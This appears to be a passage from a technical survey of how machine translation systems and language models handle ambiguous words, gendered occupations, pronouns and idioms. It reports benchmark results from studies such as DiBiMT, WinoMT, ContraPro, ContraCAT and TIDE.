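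Two unsupervised entries, which learned to translate without paired sentences, mostly gave each word the same translation regardless of context. One of them translated *Preis* ("price" or "prize") as "call" almost every time. The two systems' accuracies were 47 and 43 percent. A system with one fixed translation for each of the 20 nouns would cover 20 of the 45 senses, for an accuracy of 44 percent if all senses have equally many examples.

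ContraWSD covers few words because people had to compile it. MuCoW, the 2019 test by Raganato and colleagues, was built almost entirely automatically. A program aligns the words in large collections of translated text and groups each word's translations into senses with the help of BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. It then picks sentences for each sense. One version, which tests how systems score given translations, has nearly 240,000 sentence pairs in 11 language pairs. Another, which tests the translations systems produce themselves, has 15,600 sentences in 9 language pairs.

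This scale reduces the test's accuracy. When the researchers checked the sense groups for 50 German words by hand, 67 percent were correct. For a sentence about draining pasta and returning it to the *pot*, the list of acceptable German translations includes the words for a flowerpot and a chamber pot. A Transformer that scored 86 percent on ContraWSD scored only 67 percent on MuCoW, and noise in MuCoW may explain some of the gap.

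Comparisons within MuCoW are more reliable than its absolute scores. MuCoW separates senses that occur mainly in film subtitles from the rest, because most of the systems in the 2019 WMT contest specialised in news. Facebook's English–German system used a correct word in 83 percent of the cases that the program could classify, but in only 56 percent for the subtitle senses. This gap is expected, because a system's starting odds for each sense come from its training text. At least compared with film dialogue, news seldom uses *pot* to mean marijuana, and it uses *watch* more often for a wristwatch than for a spell of guard duty.

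### Measuring the pull of frequent senses

DiBiMT tests defaults more directly. Campolungo and colleagues introduced it in 2022, and Martelli and colleagues extended it from five target languages to eight. It has 667 English sentences, each containing one ambiguous noun or verb. For *shot* in *He poured a shot of whiskey*, the Spanish list of right translations includes *trago* and *chupito*, and the list of wrong ones includes *tiro* (a gunshot) and *inyección* (an injection). Annotators checked all the lists by hand and rejected almost 60 percent of the translations that BabelNet had proposed as correct.

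A program searches each output for words from the two lists. Accuracy is the number of right translations divided by the total number of right and wrong ones, so outputs that match neither list are not counted.

The benchmark also ranks the senses of each word by how often they occur in SemCor, a collection of English text with sense labels. It uses the rank *k* of the sense in a sentence as a weight, so that rarer senses count for more:

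sense frequency influence = Σ (*k* × right*ₖ*) / Σ (*k* × (right*ₖ* + wrong*ₖ*))

Here right*ₖ* and wrong*ₖ* are the numbers of right and wrong translations for senses of rank *k*. Suppose a system correctly translates one word used in its most common sense and another used in its second most common sense, but mistranslates a third used in its ninth most common sense. Its accuracy is 2/3, or 67 percent, and its sense frequency influence is (1 + 2) / (1 + 2 + 9), or 25 percent. A system that did equally well at every rank would score the same on both measures. A similar score weights each translation by the word's number of senses instead of the sense's rank.

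The table gives averages over the target languages, in percent, for some of the 22 systems. GPT-4 is the June 2023 version.

| System | Accuracy | Sense frequency influence | Outputs matching neither list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71.1 | 64.4 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 69.8 | 60.4 | 37 |
| DeepL | 65.7 | 54.7 | 15 |
| NLLB-200 (3.3 billion) | 57.8 | 48.1 | 33 |
| Google Translate | 56.9 | 48.2 | 16 |
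| Opus MT (one model per language pair) | 36.0 | 27.2 | 26 |

All 22 systems scored lower when rare senses were given more weight. Accuracy was on average 34.5 points lower for senses of rank 9 and beyond than for the most common sense, and the better systems lost nearly as much as the weaker ones. The number of senses a word had made less difference. The ten best systems were 17 points less accurate on words with 14 or more senses than on words with fewer than 6, and the other systems were 27 points less accurate.

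Two further measures cover only the errors. In 51 percent of them the system chose the word's most frequent sense, and in 76 percent it chose a sense more frequent than the right one. The words have between 10 and 11 senses on average, and the right one ranks about fifth in frequency on average, so a system that picked wrong senses at random would choose a more frequent one a little under half the time and the most frequent one roughly a tenth of the time. The actual errors are thus heavily skewed towards frequent senses, though the measures exaggerate this a little because they count a wrong word that fits several senses as the most frequent of them.

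The accuracies probably understate what the systems can do. Annotators checked unmatched outputs from seven of the systems and added the words they found to the lists. This raised accuracy by about 20 points on average, so many unmatched translations were evidently right. They did not do this for GPT-4, and a quarter of its outputs still match neither list. The sentences are also hard by design. They come from dictionary examples and include *Bark the roof of a hut*, where *bark* means to cover with bark. GPT-4's 29 percent error rate on these sentences therefore doesn't show how often it mistranslates ambiguous words in ordinary text such as a newspaper.

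### Language models and rare senses

Large language models lead that table, but they don't beat translation models in every comparison. In *Using Language Models to Disambiguate Lexical Choices in Translation*, Barua, Subramanian and colleagues (2024) built DTAiLS, a set of 1,377 English sentences for translation into nine languages, seven of which have relatively little translated text. The target languages draw finer distinctions between meanings of English words that are not ambiguous by themselves. Farsi, for example, uses *khorma* for a ripe, dried date, *rotab* for a fresh, soft one and *kharak* for an unripe one. Three native speakers per language chose the best translation of each word based on the English sentence alone, and the researchers kept sentences where the majority agreed with the original translation.

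GPT-4 picked the right word in 67 to 85 percent of sentences, depending on the language. NLLB-200 and MADLAD-400, two translation models, beat it on Hindi and Telugu, roughly matched it on four languages, and trailed it by 4 to 15 points on the other three. In seven of the nine languages, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma 1.1 (7 billion) did worse than a rule that always picks the most common word in the test set.

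An additional experiment suggests that the smaller models' errors come from not knowing how words such as *khorma* and *rotab* differ, rather than from failing to use context. The researchers had GPT-4 write short English descriptions of when each word applies and added these to the smaller models' prompts. Accuracy on the same sentences rose by up to 23 points, so the models could evidently use the context once they knew what the words meant. A model can't use a clue such as "dried" to choose *khorma* if it doesn't know that *khorma* are dried.

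Hints about the subject matter help less. Man, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DMDTEval*, tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on English sentences from five fields, with words whose Chinese translation depends on the field. In a legal text, for instance, *system* should become 体系 (a framework), but the model tends to write 系统. The model translated 41 percent of the ambiguous words correctly with a plain request and 45 percent when the prompt named the field. The best prompt, which also divided the task into steps, reached 46 percent. When the same step-by-step prompt asked the model to work out the field for itself, accuracy fell to 37 percent. The score accepts only translations that suit the field, which may be stricter than a reader would be about pairs as close as 体系 and 系统.

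A model's default reading can also come from another language. In *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026) asked 16 language models for five meanings of common words in nine languages and checked the answers against dictionaries. French *cravate* is a necktie, but models also used it for a rope or a fastening, which are senses of English *tie*. On average, 20 to 41 percent of a model's meanings were invalid. For French words, the share was 18 percent for GPT-4.1 and 17 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, both released in 2025. English dictionaries listed about 70 percent of the invalid meanings. Asking for five meanings pushes a model to invent some when a word has only two or three, so these rates are weak evidence of how often such errors occur in translation. But the results suggest that the common senses of English words affect how models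 handle other languages.

Language models also have trouble with rare word senses within a single language. *Inspicio* (2026) reports that in recent tests larger models did better, and GPT-4o came close to systems built for the task but not to expert human annotators. Rare and subtle senses still caused errors. *BALANCER* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough, 2026) also finds that language models struggle with less frequent senses. It introduces a pipeline that looks up outside information and makes the model consider all of a word's senses evenly. The pipeline set new records on two benchmarks of rare and difficult senses. In the odds formula, considering the senses evenly amounts to resetting the starting odds to 1 to 1, so a modest clue is enough. This should cause more errors on common senses when the clue is weak or misleading.

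These results do not measure how well the strongest models of late 2026 translate rare senses. GPT-4 is more than three years old, and accuracy on these tests has risen with each generation and with model size. But from the recurrent networks of 2017 to GPT-4, systems have translated common senses correctly most of the time, and their errors have been concentrated on rare ones.

### When the sentence states the gender

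Occupations provide a cleaner test of defaults, because a single pronoun can show a person's gender. In *The doctor asked the nurse to help her with the procedure*, the word *her* shows that the doctor is a woman, so Spanish needs *la doctora*. In 2019, Gabriel Stanovsky, Noah Smith and Luke Zettlemoyer built WinoMT, a test of 3,888 such sentences. It has equal numbers of men and women, many of them in jobs stereotypically associated with the other gender.

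Yehudai and colleagues explain that a program finds the translation of the occupation in the output, identifies its grammatical gender and compares it with the English pronoun. The measure of bias is the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit the stereotype and those that go against it. In a human check, the program was reliable for 85 percent of translations. According to *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025), every system in the 2019 study showed significant bias. The 2025 paper applies the test to German source sentences, where the grammar marks gender more often than in English, and still finds bias in most of its six systems, which include GPT-4o mini.

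A system can get sentences that fit the stereotype right without using the pronoun, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence that it uses the pronoun. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (Manna, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) therefore pairs sentences that differ only in *he* and *she*, and counts a pair only if the system gets both right. In *The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books*, "the librarian" has to be translated into Italian as *la bibliotecaria*, and with *he* it has to be *il bibliotecario*. A system that always uses the masculine, or always follows the stereotype, scores zero.

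The researchers tested three translation models this way. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) added three language models with 7 billion parameters each. TowerBase is Llama 2 with further training on translations and other multilingual text. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests with good responses, here mostly about translation. All figures are for English to Italian.

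| System | Pronoun fits the stereotype | Pronoun goes against it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus MT | 55.7% | 34.2% | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 (600 million) | 74.9% | 47.3% | 30.2% |
| mBART | 76.6% | 54.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 | 64.8% | 40.1% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 65.2% | 36.6% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 75.9% | 49.7% | 36.7% |

Even the best system adapted to the pronoun in fewer than two pairs out of five, although the sentences contain the clue it needed. When Yehudai and colleagues ran three programs built to link English pronouns to nouns on WinoMT, the programs found the right person in 77 to 84 percent of sentences. The scores in the table are a little too harsh because the test counts a translation as an error when the program detects no gender in it, even if the translation is good and leaves the gender unspecified. This can happen with Italian nouns such as *analista*,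 which have one form for both genders.

For jobs that the test classes as typically male, both systems made far more errors with *she* than with *he*. mBART was right in 92 percent of the sentences with *he* and 36 percent of those with *she*, and Llama 2 in 90 and 10 percent. Half of the pairs involve typically male jobs, so the published shares imply that Llama 2 got both versions right in about 7 percent of those pairs and in 19 percent of the pairs with typically female jobs. Llama 2 therefore uses feminine forms mostly for typically female jobs. Newer systems make the same kind of mistake at least some of the time. In September 2025, ChatGPT used the feminine *la governante* for a housekeeper whom the sentence calls *he*, and the masculine *il contadino* for a farmer whom it calls *she*.

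Manna and colleagues measured the default itself by rewriting the sentences with *they*, as in *The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair*. The English then gives no gender, so the system's choice shows its starting preference, which the researchers call prior bias. They report that instruction tuning reduced the preference for the masculine and improved the use of gendered pronouns as cues. From TowerBase to TowerInstruct, accuracy on women rose from 23 to 52 percent, accuracy on men fell from 78 to 73 percent, and the share of pairs with both the female and male versions right tripled.

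A weaker default could produce much of that gain by itself. Suppose a system starts with odds of 10 to 1 for the masculine, and *she* favors the feminine by 4 to 1. The system chooses the masculine even with *she*, so the pair fails. If training lowers the starting odds to 2 to 1, the system chooses the feminine with *she* and still chooses the masculine with *he*, so the pair succeeds, although the network responds to the pronoun as strongly as before. The count of successful pairs can't distinguish a weaker default from better use of the pronoun.

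## Pronouns: using context or following a shortcut

With English *it*, as with *he* and *she* in the Italian pairs, a score can rise because the system favors its default less or because it uses context better. In German, *it* becomes *es* far more often than *er* or *sie*, so a system can get many pronouns right without working out what they refer to. ContraPro, the 2018 test by Müller and colleagues that contains the bat and the locked door, has become a standard measure of how often systems choose the right pronoun.

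### From subtitles to test items

The subtitles come from the OpenSubtitles collection. Software matched the English words to the German ones, parsed the sentences and grouped words that refer to the same thing, a step called coreference resolution. The researchers kept a sentence pair only if *it* matched a German *er*, *sie* or *es*, both pronouns belonged to such a group, and the nouns in the two groups also matched. They then drew 4,000 of these pairs at random for each German pronoun. They recorded how many sentences back the antecedent was but did not balance the test by distance.

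The *es* items come from a looser search because the German software doesn't resolve *es*, which usually refers to a whole clause or to nothing, as in *es regnet* ("it is raining"). The researchers selected these items using only the English groups, some of which contain no noun.

Each item consists of the human translation and two copies, each with one of the other pronouns. Where a sentence also has a possessive such as *seine* ("its"), the researchers changed it to agree with the new pronoun so that the copy stayed grammatical.

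ContraPro is harder than ordinary text because it contains *er*, *sie* and *es* in equal numbers. In the 2018 systems' training data, *es* made up 70 percent of the cases where *it* was translated as one of these pronouns, *sie* 18 percent and *er* 12 percent. A system that always chose *es* would match 70 percent of those cases but get only a third of the ContraPro items right.

### Results by pronoun

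The table gives contrastive accuracies, in percent, for some of the 2018 systems.

| System | All | *es* | *er* | *sie* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, sentence-level | 44 | 85 | 17 | 31 |
| Recurrent, previous English sentence | 43 | 80 | 20 | 29 |
| Recurrent, previous sentence in both languages (best system) | 60 | 87 | 45 | 48 |
| Transformer, sentence-level | 47 | 81 | 22 | 38 |
| Transformer, previous English sentence | 49 | 84 | 23 | 39 |
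| Transformer, previous sentence in both languages | 49 | 91 | 20 | 36 |

Most of the sentence-level system's correct answers were on *es*, its default reading. The best system improved mainly on the other two pronouns, by 28 points on *er* and 17 on *sie*, so it must have used the context. It still got more than half of the *er* and *sie* items wrong.

The context-aware Transformers beat the sentence-level Transformer by only one or two points. Even that small gain is misleading for the last system in the table, because its accuracy rose by 10 points on *es* and fell by 2 on each of the other pronouns, as it would if the system defaulted to *es* more often. The sentence-level Transformer did better than the sentence-level recurrent model when the antecedent was in the same sentence, with 70 percent right against 57, but both got 41 percent when the antecedent was further back.

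Transformers did much better after training on subtitles, the kind of text the test comes from. In *Diving Deep into Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation*, Huo, Herold and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers on 22.5 million subtitle sentences. The sentence-level system scored 48.7 percent on ContraPro. Attaching the previous English sentence to the current one raised this to 64.3, and attaching the previous sentence in both languages raised it to 82.6. The previous English sentence helps even though the gender belongs to the German noun, because an English noun often has the same German translation each time. On ordinary subtitles, the three systems' BLEU scores were within a point of one another.

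### Why distant antecedents look easier

Müller and colleagues found that all their systems, including those that received no context, did better on pronouns with the most distant antecedents than on pronouns with antecedents one sentence back. They attribute this to the mix of pronouns, since *es* becomes more common with distance.

If the sentence-level recurrent system got 85 percent of *es*, 17 percent of *er* and 31 percent of *sie* right wherever the antecedent was, its accuracy at each distance would depend only on how many items there called for each pronoun. Their figures make it possible to check this.

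| Sentences back to the antecedent | Share of *es* items | Accuracy expected from the mix | Actual accuracy | Best context-aware system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same sentence) | 36% | 46% | 57% | 65% |
| 1 | 27% | 40% | 38% | 58% |
| 2 | 42% | 49% | 47% | 55% |
| 3 | 48% | 53% | 52% | 55% |
| More than 3 | 75% | 70% | 67% | 75% |

When the antecedent is at least one sentence back, the actual accuracy is within three points of the expected accuracy, so the mix accounts for practically all of the rise. The system clearly beats the expected accuracy only in the first row, because its input there includes the antecedent. Müller and colleagues suspect that so many *es* items have distant antecedents because the search for those items was looser.

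The best system could look back only one sentence, yet it also beat the sentence-level system when the antecedent was further away. The researchers attribute this to chains like the one in the door example, where a system gets the item right by repeating the *sie* from the previous German sentence. The system with only English context, which can't do this, scored lower than the sentence-level one at every distance beyond the current sentence.

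Repeating the previous pronoun is a correct use of context, and it is sensible in a chain of pronouns that refer to the same thing. But it is a shortcut, because it works without identifying what the pronoun refers to, and it fails when the previous pronoun refers to something else.

### Attacks on the context

Working out what a pronoun refers to takes more steps. *ContraCAT* (Stojanovski, Krojer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example *The cat and the actor were hungry. It was hungrier.* A translator has to identify what *it* could refer to, which excludes the actor, then choose the cat, and know that the German *Katze* is feminine and needs *sie*. To test whether systems do anything similar, the researchers changed ContraPro's context sentences in ways that should not stop a careful reader from choosing the right pronoun.

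Their system was a Transformer trained on about 16.7 million subtitle examples, each joined to the previous sentence in both languages. The training data excluded every document that ContraPro draws on. The system scored 75 percent on the unmodified test, compared with 46 percent for a sentence-level version.

| Change to the context | Items | Before | After | Sentence-level system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
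| Put "it is true:" in front of the previous sentence | 12,000 | 75% | 64% | 46% |
| Turn the antecedent into "Maria's ..." | 3,838 | 73% | 58% | 23% |
| Replace the German antecedent with a synonym of another gender | 1,531 | 70% | 64% | 27% |

The last two changes apply only to items with a suitable recorded antecedent. Two-thirds of the items have one, presumably the 8,000 *er* and *sie* items, since the German software did not resolve *es*. This would explain why the sentence-level system, which tends to produce *es*, does so badly on these subsets.

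The exact wording of an added phrase made a large difference. Accuracy fell to 65 percent when the previous sentence ended in "and it is true", but only to 70 when it ended in "and that is true". The two phrases mean the same, but the first adds another *it*, which would mislead a system that repeats earlier pronouns. When "it is true:" came before the original sentence, putting that sentence in quotation marks lowered accuracy from 64 to 55 percent. Adding "but why" lowered accuracy by little more than a percentage point.

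The results for possessive phrases support the same conclusion. *It* can refer to a cat but hardly to a woman called Maria, so "the cat's voice" should distract the system more than "Maria's voice". But "the cat's" lowered accuracy from 73 to 67 percent, while "Maria's" lowered it to 58 percent. Male names lowered accuracy about as much as female ones.

Replacing the antecedent tests whether the system reads the German noun or relies on the gender that the English noun usually has in translation. For example, *der Vorhang* and *die Gardine* both mean "the curtain", so the right pronoun changes from *er* to *sie* while the English stays the same. In a sample of 100 items, the system went from right to wrong on 14, and only 4 of these had a doubtful synonym. Accuracy on the whole subset fell by 6 points, so if the sample is typical, about 8 items in 100 went from wrong to right. Some of these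 may have had a neuter noun swapped in, which makes an item easier for a system that defaults to *es*.

Some of the lost points are not evidence against the system. "The company's" introduces something that *it* could refer to, and Stojanovski and colleagues accept that this should have some influence. A system may also do worse on subtitles that begin "it is true:" merely because few appeared in its training data. The attacks show that the system's choices are easily disrupted, but not which shortcuts it follows.

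### One step at a time

The researchers wrote templates that each isolate one step of the task, and filled them from short lists of animals, foods, drinks and professions. The table gives the accuracies in percent. The last column is for the same system after a retraining experiment described below.

| What the template tests | Example | Sentence-level | With context | With context, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
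| Gender of a German noun | *I saw a cat. It was big.* | 23 | 94 | 94 |
| Ruling out a human | *The cat and the actress were happy. However it was happier.* | 44 | 44 | 71 |
| Repeated words | *The dog ate the nut and the cow drank the milk. It drank the milk quickly.* | 33 | 47 | 51 |
| World knowledge | *The cat ate the cookie. It was hungry.* | 32 | 56 | 54 |
| Reference to an event | *The cat ate the carrot. It came as a surprise.* | 100 | 96 | 46 |
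| *It* that refers to nothing | *The cat ate the sausage. It was raining.* | 100 | 100 | 97 |

The context-aware system has learned the genders of German nouns. The first template tests 2,051 nouns, each as the only possible antecedent, and the system matched the pronoun to the noun's gender 94 percent of the time. Its errors elsewhere must therefore come from the earlier steps.

When the system had to rule out a human, it chose *es* every time. It scored 44 percent because *es* is correct for that share of the items. The list has nine masculine, nine feminine and seven neuter animals, and the template pairs each animal only with people of a different gender, so the answer is a neuter animal in 1,120 of the 2,560 items. The sentence-level system got the same score.

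The repeated words should show which animal the pronoun refers to, since only the cow drank milk. The system scored 47 percent, while picking one of the two animals at random would score 50. It mostly chose the animal mentioned first. When only the verb was repeated, it scored 64 percent if the verb came from the first clause and 39 percent if it came from the second. It did only slightly better, at 56 percent, when the answer depended on knowing that a cat can be hungry and a cookie can't.

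Near-perfect scores on events and rain are no evidence of understanding, because *es* is always right there. The sentence-level system got them all.

Other templates have no right answer and show which pronoun the system defaults to. In sentences like *Wow! She unlocked it*, where nothing identifies what *it* refers to, the system chose *es* 91.5 percent of the time. One exception was the verb *unlocked*, for which it preferred the feminine pronoun, probably because people mostly unlock doors and the German word for door is feminine. When a sentence had a subject and an object that could both be the antecedent, as in *The cat ate the egg. It was big*, the system chose the object's gender 72 percent of the time.

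The neuter default also appears when systems generate their own translations. In 2023, Yehudai and colleagues had Opus MT translate sentences in which *it* refers to one of two nouns. A neuter pronoun appeared in 68 percent of its German translations, although only 22 percent of the nouns were neuter. The other systems in the study, including Google Translate and Microsoft Translator, showed a similar trend.

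### Retraining without antecedents

If the bias toward *es* causes so many errors, reducing it should help. Stojanovski and colleagues searched their subtitles for examples in which *it* refers to something outside the current and previous sentences. In one, a speaker asks how much someone wants for *it*, and the German has *er*, though nothing in the input shows why. They made two copies of each example, one with each of the other German pronouns, left the English unchanged, and continued training on about 207,000 examples in total. The system thus learned that *er*, *sie* and *es* are about equally likely when there is no evidence.

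Accuracy on ContraPro rose from 75.4 to 85.3 percent. Further training on the same examples without the altered copies added only two points, so most of the gain came from the copies.

| System | All | *er* | *sie* | *es* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 75.4 | 64.0 | 66.8 | 95.3 |
| After retraining | 85.3 | 88.2 | 90.6 | 77.2 |

The added examples contain no antecedents, so they can't teach a system what a pronoun refers to. In the odds formula for ambiguous words, they change the starting odds but not the strength of each clue.

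When a system's default preference for *es* is weaker, a masculine noun in the previous sentence that was too weak a clue before can be enough to produce *er*, just as a weaker masculine default lets *she* change the Italian translation. But if the previous sentence contains a masculine and a feminine noun that influence the choice equally, *er* and *sie* are equally likely, however strong the default for *es* is. The system can then choose between them only by working out which noun the pronoun refers to.

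The template results fit this account. Accuracy rose from 44 to 71 percent on the template that requires ruling out a human, where the old default had prevented the system from using *er* or *sie*. On the two templates that require choosing between competing nouns, accuracy rose by only 4 points for repeated words and did not improve for world knowledge.

Accuracy on *it* referring to an event fell from 96 to 46 percent. The researchers think the software that selected the training examples had also picked sentences with this kind of *it*. It can only be translated as *es*, so the altered copies of these sentences would have been wrong, and the system would have learned from them. ContraPro can't detect this drop because it contains only pronouns that refer to nouns.

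Retraining also made the system more vulnerable to one of the attacks. When the researchers replaced German antecedents with synonyms, its accuracy fell from 93 to 67 percent. One possible reason is that the system no longer defaulted to *es* and more often chose the gender of the English noun's usual German translation, even when the preceding German sentence contained a different noun. With "it is true:" in front, accuracy fell by only 4 points, from 85 to 81 percent, compared with 11 before retraining.

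Whether the retrained system is better depends on the text. ContraPro has twice as many *er* and *sie* items as *es* items, so a shift away from *es* raises the score. Weighted by the pronoun frequencies in the 2018 training data, accuracy is about 86 percent before retraining and 81 percent after. These are rough estimates because those frequencies include uses like *es regnet* that the test leaves out. A version of the retraining that shifted the default less scored 81.3 percent on ContraPro and would reach about 88 percent with the same weighting. Stojanovski and colleagues note that errors on *es* would be more visible in practice.

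A separate experiment also found that a weaker default pronoun does little to help a system work out what a pronoun refers to. *Wino-X* (Emelin and Sennrich, 2021) tested pairs of sentences such as *The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large*. Changing *large* to *small* changes what *it* refers to. The design is balanced, so a system that ignores the deciding word scores 50 percent. Three Transformers, with 66 to 611 million parameters, scored between 50 and 51 percent for German, while human raters averaged 84. The models' pronoun preferences followed the frequencies in the training data.

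The researchers then trained one of these systems further on some of the items. Its gender bias, measured as the correlation between a pronoun's gender and the system's choice, fell by 71 percent, but its accuracy rose only from 51 to 52 percent. Accuracy reached 56 percent when they also penalized the system for giving a wrong pronoun a higher probability than the right one. The sentences are also hard for software built specifically to resolve English pronouns, which got 51 to 61 percent right in Yehudai and colleagues' tests.

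### How far the shortcuts go

The 2020 context-aware system scored higher than its sentence-level version under every attack. Its worst score with an added phrase was 55 percent, against 46 for the sentence-level version. With "Maria's" it scored 58 percent against 23, and with the synonyms 64 against 27. Stojanovski and colleagues conclude that the system does handle reference, but probably by brittle rules. Even a crude rule, such as taking the gender of the nearest noun, is sensitive to context and often uses it correctly.

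How much harm such a rule does depends on how often a pronoun could refer to more than one noun. The templates nearly always contain a second candidate, which makes them harder than most conversation. Subtitle sentences in Huo and colleagues' data average eight words, which leaves little room for one. Yehudai and colleagues checked for competing nouns in 50 naturally occurring sentences that link a person to a pronoun. In 45 of the Hebrew translations and 33 of the French ones, no second noun needed a different gender, so a system could get the sentence right without choosing between candidates.

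A high ContraPro score can therefore come from using context or from following a shortcut, even in newer models. In 2026, Maka and colleagues measured a score of 83 percent for EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, when it was given one sentence of context. The retrained system of 2020, which could barely tell which of two animals had drunk the milk, scored slightly higher.

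## Idioms: does the translation change with the context

An idiom such as *spilled the beans* has two readings, and most languages need different words for a revealed secret and for beans on the floor. A tester can put the phrase into two sentences, one for each reading, and see whether the translation changes. If it does, the system is sensitive to context, but it may still use that context incorrectly, by rewording the phrase while keeping the wrong reading or by abandoning a reading that was right. An unchanged translation can also be correct. Chinese 冰山一角, like English "the tip of the iceberg", can describe ice or a company's problems, so a translator can use the same four characters for both.

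### How TIDE pairs the two readings

Lee and colleagues built TIDE in 2023 to make this comparison. It has 512 items, one per idiom, each with an ambiguous phrase and two longer sentences that contain the phrase word for word, one figurative and one literal. For example, *was foaming at the mouth* describes a man after a betrayal in the figurative sentence and a rabid dog in the literal one. The clue is always in the same sentence as the idiom.

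The researchers selected 700 idioms with a plausible literal reading and had GPT-4 write the three texts for each. A program checked that the phrase appeared unchanged in both sentences. It also rejected words such as *literally*, *physically* and *because*, since GPT-4 tended to use them to explain the idiom instead of inventing a situation for it.

Two crowdworkers then labelled each sentence, without seeing its partner, as figurative, literal, ambiguous or unusable. The researchers dropped an item if either worker doubted that the literal sentence was literal, but they kept a figurative sentence even if only one worker called it figurative. They were stricter with literal sentences because GPT-4 was less reliable at writing them. Some of the figurative sentences may therefore be less clear than the literal ones, which would make a system that defaults to the literal reading look slightly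 worse than it is.

In mid-2023, the researchers had two translation models, Opus MT and NLLB, and two language models, ChatGPT and PaLM 2, translate the items into Spanish, Hindi, German, Hungarian, Korean, Chinese, Hebrew and Yoruba. They left out GPT-4 because it had written the sentences. They asked the language models simply to translate, without mentioning idioms. For 50 randomly chosen idioms, one native speaker each of Chinese, Korean, Hebrew and Yoruba judged the translations without knowing which system had produced them.

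### Which reading systems choose without context

The systems first translated the ambiguous phrase alone, which shows their default readings.

According to the four judges, Opus MT and NLLB chose the figurative reading only 4 to 20 percent of the time. PaLM 2 chose it 28 to 46 percent of the time, depending on the language. ChatGPT ranged from 62 percent for Chinese to 6 percent for Yoruba. The Yoruba figure is probably low more because ChatGPT has a poor command of the language than because it defaults to the literal reading, since its Yoruba translations of the full sentences were nonsense.

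An automatic check in all eight languages counted the English words that had no counterpart in the translation. Less literal translations leave more of these words. The language models left more words unmatched than the translation models in every language, and Opus MT was always the most literal system. The differences were smaller for languages with less text on the web.

### An automatic measure of change

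To measure sensitivity without human judges, Lee and colleagues compared the translation of the ambiguous phrase with the translations of the two full sentences:

sensitivity = | contained(*p*ₐ, *p*ₗ) − contained(*p*ₐ, *p*_f) |

Here *p*ₐ is the translation of the phrase alone, *p*ₗ that of the literal sentence and *p*_f that of the figurative one. The function "contained" gives the share of *p*ₐ that reappears in the longer translation, from 0 to 1. A system that ignores context translates the phrase the same way everywhere, so the difference between the two shares is zero. If *p*ₐ appears in only one of the two sentence translations, the context has changed how the phrase is translated.

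The researchers computed the shares both by counting matching runs of characters and with BERTScore, which uses a neural network to match each word with the most similar word in the longer text. Counting whole words is enough to show how the formula works.

These German translations of *She spilled the beans* are invented. The literal sentence adds *on the kitchen floor*, and the figurative one adds *to a reporter*.

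| Case | Phrase alone | Literal sentence | Figurative sentence | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Right both times | Sie verschüttete die Bohnen | Sie verschüttete die Bohnen auf dem Küchenboden | Sie verriet einem Reporter das Geheimnis | 4/4 − 1/4 = 0.75 |
| 2. Wrong for the reporter | Sie verschüttete die Bohnen | Sie verschüttete die Bohnen auf dem Küchenboden | Sie ließ vor einem Reporter Bohnen fallen | 4/4 − 2/4 = 0.50 |
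| 3. Right both times | Sie packte aus | Sie verschüttete die Bohnen auf dem Küchenboden | Sie verriet einem Reporter das Geheimnis | 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 |

In the first case, the system defaults to the literal reading but switches to *verriet das Geheimnis* ("revealed the secret") for the reporter. The formula correctly gives this a high score.

In the second case, the woman drops actual beans in front of the reporter. The reading is wrong, but the system has reworded the sentence, and the formula counts that as sensitivity to context.

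In the third case, the system translated both sentences correctly, exactly as in the first case, but it translated the phrase alone with another German idiom, *packte aus* ("told all"), which appears in neither translation. Only *Sie* ("she") reappears in each, so the shares are equal and the score is zero, the same as for a system that ignores context. BERTScore would probably give a value slightly above zero, because *packte aus* is closer in meaning to revealing a secret than to spilling food.

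The formula also ignores the direction of the change because it takes the absolute value. A system that translated the phrase literally in the reporter sentence and figuratively in the kitchen floor sentence would score 0.75, the same as the first system.

The measure can still rank systems when averaged over many idioms, if these accidents affect all the systems about equally. The language models ranked ahead for most languages, and Opus MT ranked last for all of them. The researchers divided each score by the average for its language, so scores can't be compared across languages.

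### What the human judges add

The judges decided which reading each translation used. A system passed on an idiom only if it used the figurative reading in the figurative sentence and the literal reading in the literal one. The first and third cases in the table therefore pass and the second fails, regardless of the wording.

As in the test with paired *he* and *she* sentences, a system that always chooses the same reading scores zero. A system that chooses at random scores about 25 percent. The score cannot exceed the system's accuracy on the kind of sentence it handles worse.

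Taken strictly, the criterion counts a system as insensitive even when it correctly uses an equivalent idiom that preserves both readings, such as the Chinese one about the iceberg.

ChatGPT passed 76 percent of the 50 idioms in Chinese and PaLM 2 passed 72 percent, a difference of two idioms, which is too small to rank one above the other. Both did worse in target languages with less available text, and ChatGPT produced nonsense in Yoruba. The translation models Opus MT and NLLB passed 11.5 and 34.5 percent overall, with less variation between languages. The gap between the language models' and translation models' averages is probably smaller than the gap between these scores, because 76 and 72 percent are the language models' results in their best language.

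Most of the translation models' failures must have been on figurative sentences, given their literal default. The scores for overall quality support this. The researchers compared the translations with human references using BLEURT, a neural network trained on human ratings. They found the following gaps in favor of literal sentences, averaged across languages:

| System | Literal sentences ahead by |
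|---|---|
| Opus MT | 16.4% |
| NLLB | 11.7% |
| PaLM 2 | 4.85% |
| ChatGPT | 2.92% |

The translation models and the language models were comparable on literal sentences, so the language models' advantage came from figurative ones. The judges' ratings of overall quality showed the same pattern, except in Yoruba, where both translation models were far better than both language models.

### How far the TIDE results reach

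TIDE tests idioms, whose meanings a system can learn as fixed units. Success with idioms may not carry over to ambiguous nouns, where GPT-4 didn't consistently beat translation models, or to pronouns, whose antecedents are often in another sentence. The source language is always English, and ChatGPT and PaLM 2 were trained on far more text in English than in most other languages. Lee and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for other source languages.

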